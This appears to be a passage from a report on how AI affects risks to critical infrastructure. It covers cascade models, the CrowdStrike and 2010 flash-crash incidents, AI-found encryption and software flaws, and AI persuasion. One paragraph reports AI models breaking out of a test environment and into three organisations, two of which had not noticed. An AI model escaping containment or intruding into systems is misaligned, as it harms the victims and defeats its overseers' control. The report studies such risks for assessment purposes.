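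The right comparison therefore depends on the decision and who is making it. Hoffmann recommends that tests of a model's potential for misuse focus on what it adds to existing methods, which is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release the model. Wisakanto and colleagues want estimates of absolute risk, meaning the total risk and not just the increase due to the model. That is more useful to a government deciding how many spare transformers to buy, since it needs them whether or not the attackers could have used another method.

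### A trial with a comparison group

We can't observe what the summer of 2026 would have been like without AI, but researchers can compare results with and without AI in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this for biology, where many experts fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus and so harm public health directly.

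The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet without AI. For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions. They had goals and equipment, but no instructions for the experiments and no one to ask.

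The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

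The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The laboratory study does show that good test scores don't guarantee laboratory skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants in the laboratory study had to handle living cells as well as answer questions, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

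The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The 2025 models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and better models could fix that. They may be less help to someone who can't keep cells alive, although a model with access to a camera might help with that too. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

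Even a modest effect could matter if the harm were large enough. If ten people tried to release a virus over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful release would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 10,000. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add 4,000 expected deaths, and a trial with 153 participants could easily fail to detect a 1.4-fold increase in success.

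### When the records hide AI's part

Outside the laboratory, assessors have to rely on records, which often don't show whether anyone used AI. A water utility's log might record that a command arrived at 3 a.m., but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the program that sent it.

On 17 August, CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reported no evidence that AI was used in the attacks on American water systems. Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet with weak or default passwords. Two days later, the agencies warned about AI-generated scripts aimed at the same type of device.

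The warning did not prove the article wrong, because it did not attribute the boil-water notices to those scripts. Even if the attackers did use AI, they may hardly have needed it to get past a default password. An assessor has to establish both that the attackers used AI and that it made a difference to the attack.

Sometimes victims don't know they were attacked. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Anthropic found the intrusions because it had kept transcripts of its tests. If a criminal runs a freely available model on a private computer, the developer has no transcript to search. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally can't tell which model is behind a harmful system.

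People can also overstate AI's role in an attack. Many of the companies that publicise AI-powered attacks sell protection against them, and a utility's managers may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI system than to admit they never changed a default password.

Assessors can limit both errors by recording "unknown" as a separate answer. Suppose investigators examine 100 break-ins and find that AI was decisive in 10 and made no difference in 20, while the other 70 left no evidence either way. AI could then have been decisive in anything from 10% to 80% of the break-ins. An assessor who reports 10% is assuming that AI made no difference in any of the 70 unknown cases.

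## Failures that spread from one system to another

In a cascade, the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on it. An assessor tracing how a failure at a waterworks could close a hospital has to know what the hospital gets from the waterworks, how long the hospital can operate without it, and whether the waterworks depends on the hospital for anything.

### Four kinds of dependence

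Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four types:

- Physical: one system needs the goods another produces. A coal-fired power station needs the coal that trains deliver, and the railway needs electricity.
- Cyber: a system needs information that arrives over a network, such as the signals that control a power grid.
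- Geographic: the systems stand so close together that one local event can damage them all. A power line and a fibre-optic cable might hang under the same bridge.
- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, often through people's decisions. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the motorways jam.

Penn State World Campus uses these definitions in a course on health care planning. A single hospital can easily have all four kinds of link. It needs oxygen deliveries and patient records, its generator may be in the same basement as its switchboard, and a false health alert could fill its waiting room with worried people.

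Petit and Lewis (2015), following Rinaldi and colleagues, call a link a dependency when it runs one way and an interdependency when it runs both ways. With a two-way link, a failure can return to the system where it started. For example, a blackout can shut down the computers that control the grid, and engineers may need those computers to restore power.

AI mostly adds cyber and logical links. A utility that uses an AI system to balance its loads now also depends on the data centre where that system runs. If a popular AI assistant advises 20,000 drivers to avoid a motorway jam by taking the same side road, it creates a logical link between the motorway and a village that the jam would not otherwise have affected. Assessors will probably find logical links the hardest to trace, because there is no cable or contract to show that they exist.

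### Cascade or common cause?

If a lorry destroys a bridge that carries a district's power line and internet cable, the district loses electricity and internet access at the same moment. The two failures have a common cause and neither caused the other, although they look like a cascade.

The North American blackout of August 2003 was a true cascade, spreading from a grid in Ohio to one in Michigan, and then to Ontario and New York. A simple way to tell a cascade from failures with a shared cause is to ask whether repairing one system immediately would save the others. New York would have kept its power if engineers had contained the trouble in Ohio, but repairing the electric cable under the bridge would not bring back the internet.

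The distinction affects what a city should buy. Batteries at the telephone exchange protect it against a cascade from the power grid, but not against the loss of the bridge that carries its cable. To guard against that, the city needs a cable that crosses the river somewhere else.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less reliable than they look. Suppose a hospital has two record systems, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses both on one day in 10,000. Now suppose both run the same software, and one day in 1,000 a bad update stops them together. The hospital then loses both on about 11 days in 10,000, even though each system alone is only slightly less reliable.

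### A model of two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out how far a failure can spread when two networks depend on each other (*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, 2009). In their example, a network of power stations needs a network of computers to control it, and the computers need electricity from the power stations.

In the model, both networks have the same number of nodes. Within each network, random links connect each node to an average of *k* others. Each power station is also paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected part of its own network and its partner works.

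The cascade starts when an accident destroys some power stations, which disables their computers. The damage also cuts other power stations off from the main part of their network, so those stations and their computers stop working. Losing these computers breaks up the computer network further, which disables more power stations, and so on until no more stations or computers fail.

When both networks have the same average number of links, the solution reduces to one equation:

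*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

Here *p* is the share of nodes that survive the accident, and *P* is the share still working when the cascade ends. A node must meet three conditions to be still working at the end. It must survive the accident, which has probability *p*. It must also have a link to the working part of its own network. An average of *kP* of its neighbours belong to that part, and the links are random, so the chance that none of them does is e^(−*kP*) and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−*kP*). Finally, its partner must have a link to the working part of the other network, which is why the bracket is squared. For a single network the equation is the same without the square.

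The equation always has the solution *P* = 0, in which everything has failed. To find out when it has another, write *y* for *kP* and rearrange:

*kp* = *y* / (1 − e^(−*y*))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at *y* = 1.2564. If *kp* is below that minimum, no positive solution exists and both networks collapse, so the threshold is *p* = 2.4554/*k*. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a misprint.) A single network collapses only below *p* = 1/*k*.

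With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until an accident destroys 75% of its nodes. The coupled pair keeps one only until about 39%:

| Nodes the accident destroys | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |
| 70% | 9% | None |

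The coupled networks collapse with little warning. As damage rises from 10% to 30%, they do only somewhat worse than a single network. At the threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work, but slightly more damage leaves none working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network breaks down continuously, whereas interdependent networks can collapse abruptly.

The cascade can also seem to be dying out when it isn't. If the accident destroys 39% of the nodes, the share still working falls to 54% in the first round, then to 45%, 41% and 39%. The losses keep shrinking for several more rounds before they grow again and destroy what is left. Buldyrev and colleagues show that a collapse takes more rounds the closer the initial damage is to the threshold.

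Their most surprising result is that hubs, nodes with an unusually large number of links, make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. Hubs help hold a single network together after random damage. In coupled networks, though, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and stop working when that node does. If the average number of links stays the same, a network with more hubs must also have more of these poorly connected nodes.

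### Real grids are different

These thresholds hold exactly only for infinitely large random networks. A more serious objection is that power grids carry flows. When a line fails, its electricity moves to parallel lines and may overload one of them hundreds of miles away, while the nearest substation keeps working. Real grids and communication networks also have batteries, and they don't pair each power station with exactly one computer.

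Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much these differences matter. They connected a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a simulated communication network, which a control centre used to spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. They then knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied how much of the grid was connected to the communication network.

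The result depended on what happened to the communication equipment in a blackout. In one version, the equipment had reliable batteries and kept working. In another, it became more likely to fail as its area lost more power. In both versions, the grid did better the more connections it had, and best when every node was connected. In a third version, generators and consumers went down as soon as their communication node failed, and every added connection made the grid more fragile. Korkali and colleagues regard that version as unrealistic because engineers design real systems to prevent this.

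Buldyrev's model includes the ways a link between networks can spread failure, but leaves out the reason for connecting them, which is that a control centre can use the link to stop a failure. A model that includes only the harms of a link will always show that having no link is better.

Korkali and colleagues' results are only partly reassuring, however. Without any communication network, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in their flow model than in a simple contagion model. They also simulated only random failures. An attacker who got into the communication network could use the same connections to send false commands, and the paper mentions that automation may let cyberattacks reach more critical components.

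*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) found that an intermediate number of links between two networks works best to limit very large cascades. The model represents load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes. A node with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. A few links to a second network cut the chance of a very large cascade by 70%, because the second network could absorb some of the load. With too many links, that chance rose again, because each network could push its excess onto the other and the two together held more load to fuel a cascade.

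Links that protected a network from its largest cascades also exposed it to more small ones and could cause larger cascades across the whole system. When the two networks differed, no single number of links was best for both. A grid owner deciding whether to build a connection may therefore make a choice that is sound for its own grid but bad for the country.

*Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (2015) found that connections between networks help with small overloads, but large initial disturbances can still cause cascades. A neighbouring grid can make up for one lost power station, but if it is short of power itself, it may fail too.

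These studies disagree on the best number of links, and all of them simplify. Neither the sand in Brummitt and colleagues' model nor the nodes in Buldyrev's follow the laws of electricity. Counting links is therefore not enough for an assessor, and it is more useful to find out what each link carries, whether it has a backup, and whether the system at either end can run without it.

### One faulty file, 8.5 million computers

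On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file that crashed computers around the world. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks, and the company regularly updates the patterns the software looks for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February, the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every test and early update allowed the 21st field to match anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific match in that field. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed for 21 values.

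According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, before it was withdrawn. Many computers then restarted and crashed repeatedly, and it was ten days before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. In Buldyrev's model, losing 1% of the nodes at random does almost no harm, but these computers belonged to organisations that pay for strong security, including hospitals and airlines, so the damage fell on services that many other people needed.

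Computers at airlines and hospitals initially crashed because they had received the same file, not because one organization's failure had caused another's. The cascade began afterwards, for example when an airline without working computers could not fly its passengers. More batteries or spare computers would not have helped much if the spares ran the same software.

CrowdStrike's most important remedy was to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers and stopping if anything went wrong. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. That would still have disrupted their users, but it probably would not have caused a worldwide outage.

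AI did not cause the CrowdStrike outage. The company's Falcon software uses AI to detect attacks, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty patterns as separate from that AI. The outage is still relevant to AI because a company that updates an AI model for thousands of customers at once could also break all their systems in the same hour.

### The flash crash

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was a cascade that spread faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses trading records from that day and the three days before it. It also quotes the official report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

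At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule works badly in a panic, because people trade more and the program therefore sells more just when buyers are disappearing. During the crash, trading per minute was nearly eight times as heavy as earlier in the day, so 9% of it was nearly eight times as many contracts.

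High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. The E-mini fell 5.1% in just over 13 minutes. By then, buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. But the cascade had already reached individual shares, where falling prices triggered customers' automatic orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

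Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for the last available contracts. They recommend short trading pauses to give buyers time to return. The five-second pause supports this recommendation, although stopping one market did not stop the fall in others.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the importance of the large sale, pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. The daily figure is a weak defence, because the sale's effect depended on how many buyers remained in those 13 minutes. CME Group's claim that the market was already under strain is better supported, since the official report also describes unusual volatility and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

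Unlike present-day AI, the selling program followed one short rule, and it did exactly what its users had asked. The other programs were separate and had different owners. The programs' combined behaviour could cause a crash even if none of them was faulty, so an assessor who tested each one alone could have approved them all.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, so many large organisations had technical trouble that people began to suspect a single cause. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, describes people on social media worrying about cyberattacks, AI and further outages. The explanations that followed were less dramatic. Most of those below come from Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*:

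| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun to install in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Two incompatible types of router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An outage in its own systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
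| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft added that its own had not come from "AI / agents". These organisations have reasons to play down an attack, and "technical issue" explains very little. But they described different faults in different systems, and a single attacker would have had to cause all of them.

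The FAA's outage has the best public explanation. It grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. According to L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. The resulting flood of messages overwhelmed the network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres.

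The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, put more of the blame on the contractor. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports his testimony that the problems began as early as 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried to install new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford called it a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Both accounts give ordinary network equipment as the cause, and neither involves AI.

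The NSA's outage was indirectly linked to AI. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency attributed the outage to routine maintenance. This is compatible with Clayton's account, since maintenance often includes patching, but it leaves unclear how rushed the work was.

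If Clayton is right, AI was one of the causes of the NSA's outage, but it is less clear that AI did harm. The flaws were in PHP before AI found them. If nobody had found them, the NSA would have avoided an outage that day but kept a weakness that an attacker might have discovered later. An assessor who counts the outage as a harm caused by AI should also count the attacks that the repairs prevented, which nobody can observe.

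None of the other outages has such a link on record. The fault at Microsoft lay in a "network fix", but the company did not say what the fix was for, so counting it among the hurried security patches would be a guess.

The number of outages in one week is weak evidence of a common cause, because independent outages can cluster by chance. Suppose an average of two independent outages this large occur each week. The chance of seven or more in a given week is below 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about one in five. If the average is only one a week, the chance over a year falls below 0.5%. The result depends on a rate that nobody has measured well. Journalists also look harder for outages once a few have made the news, and a sign-in problem at a hotel chain might have gone unreported in a quieter week.

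### What AI could change

AI could make future cascades faster, add links for them to travel along and leave people less time to stop them.

Failures can spread quickly without AI, as the 2010 flash crash showed. But at the time, only a few activities, such as trading, ran too fast for people to follow. AI agents could bring that speed to work that still waits for a person to read an email, such as ordering medicines, rerouting freight or moving a company's cash between banks. If one bank's agent reacts to a rumour by withdrawing money, and other agents react to the withdrawal, the banks could have a crisis before their managers have time to respond.

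Response time matters because some failures grow exponentially. Suppose a fault doubles the number of affected systems every ten minutes, and staff need half an hour to understand it and disconnect the source. If it starts in one system, it will have reached eight by then. If AI agents spread the fault so that the number doubles every two minutes, it will have doubled 15 times in that half hour, to more than 32,000 systems. Real cascades slow down as they run out of systems to affect, but the staff would still be far too late.

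AI could also speed up the response to a fault. A monitoring system that found the source in two minutes would limit the faster fault to a single doubling. The outcome therefore depends on whether operators first automate the systems that spread faults or the defences against them. In Korkali and colleagues' simulations, rapid automatic control made extra connections safe.

AI agents will probably increase the number of links between systems, because an agent is useful largely through its access to other systems. An agent that can read a hospital's stock list, place orders and pay suppliers connects three systems that a clerk used to connect slowly. The clerk might have questioned an order for 40,000 syringes. Replacing the clerk makes ordering faster but removes that check, unless someone builds it into the agent. Many institutions may also rely on the same AI model, so a flaw in the model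 could cause failures at many of them at once, even where their systems aren't linked.

Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity professor in London, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that more outages are likely as AI spreads, and noted that much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services. His prediction is expert opinion, and the November outages provide little support for it.

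There is evidence that AI is leaving people less time to test security patches before installing them. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to do this. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

This conflicts with the main lesson of the CrowdStrike outage, that updates should go out in stages. Suppose a utility needs five days to test a patch on a few machines and then install it on the rest. If attackers need two weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, the utility has time to do this. If AI cuts that to two days, the utility must either accept three days of exposure to a known attack or install the patch everywhere at once, which could itself cause an outage. It can partly avoid this choice by disconnecting its most important machines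 from the internet while it tests the patch, provided it knows which other systems will fail as a result.

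## Old weaknesses made worse and new ones created

In CARMA's other two routes to harm, AI amplifies a weakness that society already had or creates a new one. An assessor can tell these apart by asking whether the weakness would exist if nobody had adopted AI. If it would, AI amplifies it by making it cheaper, faster or easier to exploit; otherwise, AI created it.

To judge whether AI created or worsened a weakness, assessors have to compare the present with a world that never had AI, because considering what would happen if AI were switched off today can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital's doctors have relied on an AI prescribing assistant for so long that they can no longer work out a difficult dose. Turning the assistant off would expose this weakness without removing it, but the hospital would not have this weakness if it had never bought the assistant.

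Whether AI worsened an old weakness or created a new one affects what a government can do. A default password on a water pump is an old weakness. A utility can replace it without any regulation of AI, and the new password also keeps out intruders who don't use AI. If AI created the weakness, the remedy usually involves changing how people use AI or preparing to manage without it.

### Flaws in the internet's encryption

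On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers.

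Under the removal test, AI amplified this weakness, because the flaws would exist without it. But this leaves out most of what changed. A thief can't use a flaw that nobody knows about, and nobody was known to be able to find these, though a spy agency could have found them years ago and kept quiet. In the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, AI increased the threat by becoming able to find a vulnerability as old as the mathematics.

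AI also created a weakness here by producing secret knowledge that could be stolen. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as becoming "the private holding" of two AI labs and the officials they consult. Anyone who stole the findings, or stole a model that could reproduce them, would have a head start on everyone else. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods.

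On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements may be right, because some secrets have to last much longer than others. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption, which matters more for an informant's name than for a shoe order.

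Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption in general is not about to collapse. Even so, the companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, and they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are because the companies have not named the algorithms. For example, Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and the companies have not disclosed whether the flaws affect it.

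Anthropic and OpenAI defend the search for weak encryption algorithms by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived many attempts to break it. This is a good argument as long as defenders use the time. A bank might replace its encryption in a year, but a utility with old meters in two million homes could take ten years. Assessors can already ask the operators of each critical structure how long they would need to switch, without knowing which algorithm is weak.

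### More software flaws than anyone can fix

Software shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November 2026. Another tally reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search code.

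Programmers made many of these mistakes before anyone could search for them with AI, so AI mainly makes an existing weakness worse. The figures also make the change look somewhat larger than it is. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, the catalogue has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to add entries to it.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and this share has held steady. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would still rise from about 670 to 1,400 if the total rose from 48,150 to 100,000. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation has grown by almost 100%. The 1.4% figure may also be too low for recent flaws, because attackers have had less time to exploit them.

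Neither total measures how much damage the flaws could do. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. A thousand obscure bugs in a photo editor may also matter less than one in the software that controls a region's power stations.

Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record:

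| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) reports much the same in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

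It is fairer to compare the 217 repairs with the number of flaws Anthropic had disclosed than with all 37,966 findings, because nobody can repair a flaw before hearing about it. The findings are candidates that the model flagged, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had disclosed 5,087, so about 4% of the disclosed flaws had been repaired. By 30 November, confirmed repairs had risen to 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

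Even those figures leave out some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in the record. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record listed as fixed. The gap between finding and fixing flaws is therefore smaller than VulnCheck's headline suggests, but it is still wide.

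Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, and sorting vulnerability reports takes time they could spend on repairs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 of the reports that Anthropic made public. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

### Does finding flaws first make software safer?

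Defenders can make a strong case that using AI to find software flaws improves security. Each repair removes a flaw for every user who installs it, and a program has only so many serious flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found with AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

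In a July 2026 draft, Rescorla concludes that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time, despite some progress in using AI to secure software.

A hypothetical example shows how much users' security depends on repairing flaws. A program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers find 10% of the unfixed ones each year, so they find 10. AI then doubles their rate to 20%. If defenders first use AI to find and fix 50 flaws, attackers again find 10, and users are no worse off than before. If defenders find the same 50 but fix only 10, attackers find 18.

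Known flaws left unrepaired also become more dangerous with time, because other people can discover them. VulnCheck's September count of Glasswing's findings included two duplicates, and by November there were more than 1,600. If two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker can probably find it too.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time developers have to repair a flaw before Anthropic publishes it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the reason as the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline puts useful pressure on a large company that has been slow to act, but a volunteer with 50 reports and a day job may not finish the repair before the flaw becomes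 public.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 gave both sides some support. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and many site owners feared that attackers using AI would strike before they could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

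Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first and apparently prevented a disaster. In their rush to repair the flaws, they also disrupted websites that nobody had attacked.

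### Persuasion and impersonation

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters in the state received automated phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. The caller ID belonged to a local political official. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that political deception is old, but AI has made it much cheaper. A good impressionist could have recorded the same message, so AI made an old weakness worse.

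People often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played people recordings of real voices and AI copies of them. The listeners took a copy and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. They knew they were in an experiment, and someone who gets a call from what sounds like a crying grandchild is probably less careful.

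Chatbots can also change people's political views without pretending to be anyone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most persuasive set-up moved their opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

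Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use particular techniques raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most effective technique was to supply a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An assessor who looks only for persuasion based on psychological profiles would therefore miss a chatbot that persuades people with many claims, some of them false.

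Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

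Lin and colleagues note that 3.9 points is about four times the effect measured for political advertisements in earlier US elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots were only about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements.

Chen and colleagues also asked how a campaign would get voters to talk to the chatbot. Participants in an experiment are paid to do so, but most voters would rather not. The researchers estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they concluded that campaigns could still expand the traditional methods much more easily.

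This helps explain why large effects in experiments have not produced large effects in elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the 78 cases involved no intention to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) also concludes that fears about AI's influence on the 2024 elections were exaggerated. Both studies cover models that are now two years old, and neither can rule out small effects.

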